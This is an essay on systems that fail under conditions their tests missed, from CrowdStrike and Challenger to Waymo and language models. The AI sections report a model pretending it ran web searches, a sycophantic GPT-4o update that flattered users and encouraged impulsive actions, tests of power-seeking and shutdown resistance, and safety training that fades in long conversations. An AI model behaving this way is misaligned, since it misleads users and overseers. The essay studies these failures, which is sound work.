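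Removing the filter would have left the lander vulnerable to a broken sensor. Garlington raised a similar objection about Ariane 5. A better rule might have compared a sudden jump in a sensor reading with the terrain expected at that point on the route before rejecting the reading.

### CrowdStrike and the twenty-first field

The American security company CrowdStrike sells software called Falcon, which monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike occasionally releases new versions of the program, and between releases it sends out small files of detection rules, which the installed program reads. The company regards these files as configuration data rather than code.

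In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. The mismatch caused no failures for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.

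The company's tests missed the fault for the same reason. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases, chosen to represent normal use, all had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A separate stress test used a rule designed to match any value. The first several rules that customers received also had the wildcard and worked.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which specified an actual value for the last field. A checking program called the Content Validator had passed both because it relied on the definition that listed 21 fields. When Windows next reported activity of the relevant kind, Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20, which made it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike described the result as "a widespread outage" in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). About 99% of the Windows machines that normally ran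 Falcon were back online by 29 July.

The validator was meant to be an independent safeguard, but it took the number of fields to expect from the faulty definition. Checking the rules more often or more strictly against that definition would not have helped.

Outside testing did not prevent the failure either. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows version of the program to a Microsoft certification scheme, which includes stress tests and random inputs. The tests use the rule files current at the time, so a pass is evidence about the program in combination with those files. But CrowdStrike could send out a new file the next day without another certification.

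The CrowdStrike failure belongs in this class even though the fault was in the program from the start. It could also be called a plain coding error, and CrowdStrike now checks the number of fields whenever it builds the program. But Ariane 4 also flew for years with the unprotected conversion that later caused Flight 501 to fail. CrowdStrike's earlier evidence that the program worked was real, if narrow, and the program would have kept working if analysts had kept using wildcards.

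Of all the failures here, this was probably the easiest to prevent by testing. One test case with a specific value in the last field, field 21, would have exposed it. So would loading the new file on a few ordinary Windows machines and waiting for the next relevant event, even if nobody had thought about that field. CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule when introducing it, but did not run each later rule through the real program before sending it out. It has since started doing so.

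CrowdStrike also had no staged release for these files, so a faulty one could reach customers' machines without first being tested on a small group. The company now sends new rules to successively larger groups and checks for problems before each expansion. Knight's staged installation exposed nothing because the orders that would trigger the fault had not yet begun to arrive. Routine Windows activity was enough to trigger CrowdStrike's fault, so a release to a small group would very probably have revealed it.

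### The A320 recall and solar radiation

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet (30 metres), but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the safety board's records. The French investigation agency, BEA, reported in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the event lasted four to five seconds. The agency thought the drop probably occurred during a switchover involving the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help move the control surfaces on the tail and wings.

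Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight because, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement could overstress the aircraft's structure. The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025).

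The affected version of the computer, L104, was a safety improvement meant to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. The remedy was to return to the previous version, L103+, which took about three hours per aircraft, according to the news site AeroMorning.

A single high-energy particle of radiation can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, when it hits a computer chip. Aircraft makers have long known about this. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual protection, in which three channels make the same calculation and a vote settles any disagreement. Software can add further protection. For the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of every critical value so that the program could detect and repair a damaged one.

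If Airbus is right, a new computer was working in the same environment as before. L103+ had flown in that environment, but its record was not evidence about L104. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check and that had too little software protection, but he says this is a guess. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, was unsure whether the hardware or the software had changed. He thought L104's hardware might be more sensitive to radiation, or its software might act on some stored state that radiation could corrupt.

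It is also not settled whether radiation caused the event. When airlines were making the changes, FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that investigators had no firm conclusions. In July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). Both the order and its replacement list a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor", and neither mentions radiation. The American investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026.

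Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers argue that the French agency pointed to the switchover and did not list radiation as a likely cause. Both explanations could be true, since corrupted data could have set off a switchover, and the agency's notice was preliminary. The passengers also claim that JetBlue already knew of problems with these computers. If a court finds that it did, the incident will fit this class less well.

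Engineers can test for this kind of fault by deliberately flipping stored bits in a simulator, one at a time, and watching whether the aircraft's controls respond. They can also expose chips to a particle beam, as Ladkin recalls researchers doing with a memory chip. There are far too many combinations of bit and moment to try them all. But Daniels was surprised that the upset came so soon after L104's release, and he inferred that such bit flips are fairly common and that most designs withstand them. If so, even a modest sample of deliberate flips might have revealed the weakness.

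Reverting to the previous version was also much safer here than at Knight, because L103+ had already flown in the conditions it returned to.

### Eight cases compared

| Case | Changed condition | Had anyone recorded the limit? | Was a test feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 Flight 501 | Faster build-up of horizontal speed | Yes, in an obscure part of a mission document | Yes, on the ground with simulated signals |
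| Boeing 737 MAX | False sensor reading, several alerts and repeated activation | In part: internal documents called a reaction slower than ten seconds catastrophic | Yes, in a simulator with ordinary airline pilots |
| Knight Capital | Orders with a reused flag reaching a server with old code | No | Yes, with one order and a simulated exchange |
| Patriot at Dhahran | Over 100 hours of running, against faster targets | Vaguely: a warning without a number | Yes, by leaving the system on |
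| Therac-25 | Timing of the operator's entries, with little but software to prevent an overdose | No sign of it | Yes for the missing protection, harder for the timing fault |
| Hakuto-R | A route over a 3 km cliff | No sign of it | Yes, with the right terrain in the simulation |
| CrowdStrike | A specific value in the twenty-first field | No, and the definition gave the wrong number of fields | Yes, with one more test case |
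| A320 recall (cause not confirmed) | New computer version exposed to radiation | The general hazard, but apparently not L104's weakness | Probably, by flipping stored bits |

Someone had written down at least part of the limit before the Flight 501, 737 MAX and Patriot failures, but this prevented none of them. Ariane's limit and Boeing's ten-second finding do not seem to have reached everyone who needed them. The Army's warning reached Patriot users, but crews could not tell from it whether 100 hours was too long. A written limit helps only if it gives a figure and reaches the people about to exceed it.

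The last column is almost entirely "yes", partly because of hindsight. Once investigators have found a fault, they can easily name a cheap test for it. Beforehand, engineers have to choose from thousands of cheap tests, most of which would find nothing. The choice of cases also matters, because accidents that investigators could reconstruct are more likely to have detailed reports.

A rehearsal of real use would have exposed four of the failures, so hindsight matters less in judging them. Engineers could have simulated Ariane 5's trajectory with a real navigation unit, run a Patriot for as long as its crew did, simulated Hakuto-R's actual route, and loaded CrowdStrike's new file on an ordinary computer. They could have run these tests without suspecting a particular fault, but they needed to know how people would use the system, and the Army was wrong about how long crews would run the Patriot.

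Anticipating the other four failures required imagining something going wrong: a broken sensor, a server that missed an update, an operator typing at the wrong moment, or a flipped bit. Such events are harder to list in advance, though Boeing's engineers did consider a broken sensor.

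## How much past success says about new conditions

Ariane 4 flew for years with the conversion that later caused Flight 501 to fail, and CrowdStrike's program ran for almost five months without the twenty-first value that it later crashed trying to read. Both records were weaker evidence of reliability than they seemed, mainly because conditions changed. Even when conditions stay the same, a clean record is weaker evidence than most people expect.

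### The 3/n rule

If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply the same formula to a program that receives a stream of inputs, each with the same small chance of causing a failure.

After n passes and no failures, p may be zero or somewhat higher. To find how much higher, engineers usually look for the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

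1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3.
4. Therefore p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this value a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 tests without a failure, it is 1%. The true rate could still be above 1%, but a system with such a rate would have had less than one chance in 20 of passing all 300 tests.

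The rule works only if someone notices every failure and the tests follow the operational profile. In practice, p is an average over many conditions, some harder than others, so its value depends on how often each condition occurs. If the tests contain the conditions in the same proportions as real use, the engineers do not need to know which ones are hard.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical software has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Under the 3/n rule, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of this kind had prompted their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued in the 1993 paper that the requirements for the most critical software are often near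 or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see its first failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even these estimates assume that many short runs are as informative as one long run. Running Patriot batteries for a million hours without a failure, but restarting them every hour, would not have revealed their clock error.

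The paper examines several ways around the problem:

- **Faster testing:** If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough. But flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, and tests of it rarely run faster than real time.
- **Extrapolating from repairs:** Testers can fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.
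- **Backups written separately:** Several teams can write their own versions of a program, so that one version's bug does not stop the others. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could establish this at such low failure rates.

Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Most of the evidence for a claim of one failure in a billion hours therefore has to come from analysis of the design. That analysis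 can rest on a wrong assumption, as it did when the Ariane partners judged that BH could not grow too large.

### Failure-free miles for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar statistics to road deaths. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on their work. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles (about 440 million km), the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

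Measuring the death rate accurately takes far more driving, because the uncertainty shrinks only as deaths accumulate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 100 deaths, which would take roughly 9 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would need hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

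RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until very many of them are on the road. Much of the evidence needed to justify releasing them can therefore be gathered only after their release. Miles driven without incident also have to come from the conditions in which the cars will be used. Those driven on dry suburban streets are weak evidence about safety in snow.

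### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose a system always fails in condition B and never fails in any other. B makes up 0.01% of the conditions from which engineers randomly draw 10,000 tests. The chance that no test includes B is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the engineers see no failures, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate.

The bound is correct for the conditions they sampled, where the true failure rate is 0.01%. But if the customers then use the unchanged system in a place where B makes up 5% of conditions, it fails 5% of the time, about 170 times the bound.

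The chance of missing B depends on how common it is in the tests:

| Share of B in the conditions sampled | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss B | Failure rate if B is 5% of real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 5% |
| 0.03% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 90% | 5% |
| 0% | 100% | 5% |

If engineers know how the mix of conditions will change, they can multiply the bound by the largest factor by which any condition's share grows, because the overall failure rate cannot grow by more than that. In the example, B's share grew 500-fold, from 0.01% to 5%, so the adjusted bound is 500 times 0.03%, or 15%. This bound is loose but holds, since the true rate is 5%. The bottom row has no such factor, because a share of zero cannot be multiplied to give 5%. Ariane 4's flights belong in that row, since none of them built up horizontal speed as Ariane 5 did, and a thousand more would have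 added no evidence about the new trajectory.

Engineers who suspect B can test it on purpose. In this example one such test would be enough, and 300 passes would put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate within B. This is why engineers test extreme conditions and broken sensors far more often than they occur in service. Such testing covers only conditions that somebody has thought of, whereas a random sample of real use can include others.

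### Cold weather and the Challenger launch

When engineers have no evidence from a new condition, they can sometimes try to extrapolate from milder versions of it. In January 1986 the question was whether the space shuttle Challenger could safely launch in the cold. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had damaged some O-rings on earlier flights. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, give the temperatures of the 23 earlier launches as 53 °F to 81 °F (12 °C to 27 °C). The forecast for the Challenger launch was 31 °F (−1 °C).

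The evening before the launch, staff from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, discussed the forecast by telephone for three hours. Cherry's teaching note *Challenger* reprints an account of the call by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The participants had a chart of damaged O-rings per flight against temperature, but it left out flights without damage because people thought those flights carried no information about temperature. The remaining points formed a U, with damage at both warm and cool temperatures, and the group concluded that the record showed no temperature effect. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called the omission a mistake. Including the undamaged flights would have made the link between cold and damage visible.

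Some people on the call wanted to delay Challenger's launch until the temperature was above 53 °F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which also had the most damaged rings. Thiokol recommended launching. Gas leaked through a joint, and the shuttle was lost. Challenger is not in the class of failures defined in the first section, because the people on the call knew that the forecast temperature was outside their experience.

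Using data from 23 earlier shuttle flights, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later estimated that Challenger's launch at 31 °F carried at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure, and that waiting until 60 °F would have reduced the chance to about 2%. Even if conditions had stayed the same, 23 launches without a loss could not have ruled out a loss rate of about 12%.

The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* includes a similar calculation, which its committee offered only as an illustration of the method. The committee used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an event. For erosion (burning away) of the main O-ring in a joint, at the leak-test pressure used before the later flights, the fitted curve is:

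ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17 × temperature in °F

| Temperature | Estimated chance of erosion in each joint |
|---|---|
| 81 °F | 0.4% |
| 65 °F | 6% |
| 53 °F | 33% |
| 31 °F | 95% |

The first three rows fall within the range of earlier launches, so data from those flights could have shown them to be wrong. The last row comes entirely from extending the curve beyond that range. The committee gave it a 90% confidence interval of 50% to 100% and warned that the extrapolation added considerable uncertainty.

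The true uncertainty is even larger, because that interval assumes the curve is S-shaped. A second curve that matches the first down to 53 °F and stays at 33% below that would fit all 23 flights equally well, because none of them was colder than 53 °F. At 31 °F, however, it gives 33% instead of 95%. More flights between 53 °F and 81 °F could not show which curve is right.

Physical knowledge can help estimate risk in untested conditions. Thiokol told NASA that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat against the joint, which is a reason to expect the risk to keep rising below 53 °F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz argued that logistic regression and related models are inherently unsuited to forecasts outside the range of the data. They proposed asking experts how strong they thought the temperature effect was and calculating a separate probability of damage for each answer. This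 shows how the forecast depends on the experts' judgement, which may still be wrong.

The earlier flights provided even less information about the backup ring in each joint. The committee estimated a 28% chance that a joint's main ring would fail at 31 °F, but no backup ring had failed before Challenger, so it left the probability of a backup failure unspecified, to be estimated from engineering knowledge. A sensible decision was still possible, because launching at 31 °F was clearly riskier than at 60 °F on all of these estimates, and NASA could have postponed the launch.

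### What a proven-in-use argument requires

Companies would often rather rely on a product's service record than repeat expensive tests. Safety engineers call this a proven-in-use argument. It treats years of service as a very long test, so the 3/n rule applies with the same restrictions.

The product must be the same version, unlike the A320's L103+ and L104 computers. The operational profile must also be the same, and somebody must report and record every failure. If users report only one failure in ten, a record with no reported failures gives a bound of about 30/n rather than 3/n. Users are especially likely to leave out failures they fixed themselves, such as a program that froze and worked again after a restart.

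Taken strictly, the first requirement would set the count back to zero after every software update, however small. Conservative Bayesian methods offer a compromise. Bayesian statistics starts from a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. In the conservative versions, engineers assume as little as possible at the start. Suppose they are 90% confident that a small change introduced no new fault, and they make no claim about how bad a fault would be. Before any testing, the worst case is a 10% chance that the next run fails. After 1,000 clean runs, the worst case falls to about 1 in 25,000.

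The improvement is large because a fault that causes frequent failures would almost certainly have caused one in 1,000 runs, and a fault that causes very rare failures does little harm. But the result depends on the 90%, which has to be estimated, perhaps from how often similar changes have gone wrong. The calculation also assumes that the new version will meet the same conditions as in the 1,000 runs. Ariane's engineers could have been almost certain, and correct, that they had introduced no new fault into the navigation software, but it still failed under Ariane 5's new flight conditions.

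### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

The problem of scale is severe for AI models, because developers test with hundreds or thousands of queries and users then send billions. If a model passes 1,000 test queries, then under the 3/n rule its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to improve on this estimate by measuring how close each test query came to causing a failure.

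Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the share of bad answers the query's elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

1. Take 100 to 1,000 test queries and measure the elicitation probability of each, either from the model's internal probabilities for a particular answer or by asking the same question many times.
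2. Put the probabilities on a doubly logarithmic scale and keep the ten highest.
3. Plot these against the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to predict how risky the worst query will be among, for example, 90,000.

Like the curve for the O-rings, the line extends beyond the data. But extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives a general reason to expect a straight line. Jones and colleagues could also check their forecasts, because they had generated 100,000 queries of each kind and held some back for comparison.

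In the main experiment, the queries asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries and not just the riskiest, was too low 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

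The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must typically have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more. Most of the large errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, which measured whether sampled answers contained a key piece of the instructions, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5.

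Another experiment used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that give a model its role. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice to within five percentage points on average. They noted that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

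All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues stated that they studied only a change in the number of queries, not in their kind. They hoped that past queries would often represent future ones, but acknowledged that attackers adapt and that users put models to new uses. In the two-condition example, their method gives a much better estimate of the risk from a rare condition that the test queries come close to, but no estimate of the risk from a condition that the tests exclude.

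*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends the approach with a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk. The experiment used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and split the resulting 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% to represent real use. The forecasts were reliable, but the second group was only about 2.3 times the size of the evaluation group and came from the same pool. If the split was random, almost every query in the second group had a paraphrase in the evaluation group.

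*PosteriorBench* (2026) studies how to find likely examples of a rare behaviour efficiently, instead of waiting for one to turn up. It too works with a fixed distribution of transcripts.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write its own. They counted how often the new replies were harmful or deceptive, then compared that rate with the rate in actual use after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series.

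For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Its estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But overall it was no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Its largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

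Williams and colleagues separated the errors caused by a changed mix of conversations from those caused by differences between the simulation and the real product. The changed mix mattered less than they expected. With a perfect copy of the real product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, but the conversations came from users of the same product only months earlier. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

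The method also resembles an open-loop test, since the new model's reply never affects what the user writes next. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, though simulating them may matter more for agents.

Simulations can also be too small to catch rare failures. Williams and colleagues gave the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of including. They suggested oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, much as engineers test for broken sensors more often than sensors break. But they warned that this method could fail if a new model can do things that earlier models could not. If a model gains the ability to send e-mail, for example, the old conversations will contain few or no requests to send one.

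## AI systems that met conditions their tests had missed

Williams and her colleagues could forecast a new model's behaviour fairly well when the conversations and the product had changed little. Since 2023, driverless cars, chatbots and agents have all met conditions that differed more from those in their tests. Most of the resulting failures have no report from an independent board like the one that investigated Flight 501. The company that built the system usually investigated the failure and chose what to publish, so its account is often clear about what went wrong but vague about what the tests had covered.

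### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and braked to a stop. Its software misjudged the impact as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled the software in November. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard, but it is dangerous when someone is trapped underneath. Hakuto-R's altitude filter had a similar weakness, because it suited the usual cause of a sudden jump in the readings but was harmful when the cause was unusual.

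### Waymo cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis. The power cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at its peak. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

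Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and to occasionally ask for a confirmation check before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they worked during smaller power cuts. During a larger power cut in December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for checks at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

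Waymo did not publish the number of requests or its capacity to answer them, but an invented example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose it can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, every car gets an answer within seconds. If requests rise by a third, to twelve a minute, the queue grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front.

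The power cut made many cars request help at once, and they all depended on the same service for an answer. This was a common-cause failure of the fleet, although the cars shared no fault. Tests of a single car would not have revealed it, because each car did what its designers intended.

The case meets all three criteria for this class of failure. The checks had worked before, this power cut was larger than the earlier ones, and the cars would presumably have coped with another small one. Waymo could have rehearsed a city-wide power cut by sending simulated requests from the whole fleet to the service that answered them.

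Waymo suspended its service in the area during the power cut and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Three days later it announced that it was giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could cut the power, damage the phone network and block roads all at once, so the December power cut is poor evidence of how the cars would perform in one.

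### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* put Waymo's total at more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week. Because Waymo's cars had driven so many miles, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably already happened.

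Waymo gave its explanation in the recall filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The cars already had features that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.
3. With the new predictions, a car that was yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
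4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and it installed the correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The installation finished eight weeks after the first known case, and the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

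How well this case fits the definition depends on the component. The priority-vehicle features had a track record, and by Waymo's account the fault appeared only after the new release changed the predictions they received. Knight's Power Peg broke in a similar way when engineers moved the counter it relied on. For the car as a whole, though, a stopped school bus is an ordinary condition that every driver has to handle, and an obvious one to include in the tests engineers normally repeat on each new version. Waymo did not describe its tests in the filing, so they may have omitted stopped buses or included them without triggering the fault. The cars had driven most of the 100 million miles with earlier software, so those miles did not test the new release.

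The violations continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a question to a person in Michigan who advises the cars remotely: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The investigators had not yet determined a probable cause.

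In this incident, the software had correctly stopped the car, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's recall had changed how the software weighed priorities, which did not address this kind of error. The SEC had criticised Knight for fixing only the exact problem that had just occurred. The same criticism might apply to Waymo, although it did include other improvements around school buses in the same release.

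In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The regulator's reason was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. But a car can pass a bus without being cited, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

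Waymo has since recalled its software for two other conditions. In May 2026 it reported, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. In July it reported, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. As with the school buses, the software had to balance two sensible aims and sometimes put the wrong one first. Testing each aim separately will not reveal this kind of fault.

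### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company described the checks it carries out before a release and how this update had fared:

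- **Offline evaluations:** fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Expert testing:** experienced staff talk to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
- **Safety evaluations:** mostly tests of the harm that a malicious user could do with the model, along with its answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
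- **A/B tests:** a small number of users receive the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but it had not yet made a sycophancy test that new models had to pass. The experts were uneasy about the update and the users approved of it. OpenAI released it, and later called that the wrong decision.

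OpenAI traced the change to training, during which several reward signals score a model's answers and push it towards those that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

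Users' approval shaped the model and then served as evidence that it was good. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and the model will then look better in a trial that counts ratings. CrowdStrike's validator had the same weakness because it checked new rules against the faulty definition that had caused the problem.

The update fits the definition poorly, because real users had tried the model in the real product under almost the same conditions as the release. But OpenAI did not measure sycophancy, which its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged. The case is therefore mainly a failure of verification, like the units error on Mars Climate Orbiter, although OpenAI also overrode a vague warning.

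OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Agreeing with an angry person's plan may do much more harm than flattering someone's poem. Use had shifted towards conversations in which sycophancy was dangerous, but the tests had not changed to match.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday users' feedback and its own monitoring had shown the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The previous version had been serving the same users a few days earlier, so OpenAI did not repeat Knight's mistake of restoring old code under new conditions.

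### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in ChatGPT that, like the Patriot's clock error, grows with use. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress work more reliably in common, short exchanges. As a conversation lengthens, parts of the model's safety training may lose their effect. The model might correctly refer someone to a crisis line early on and, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

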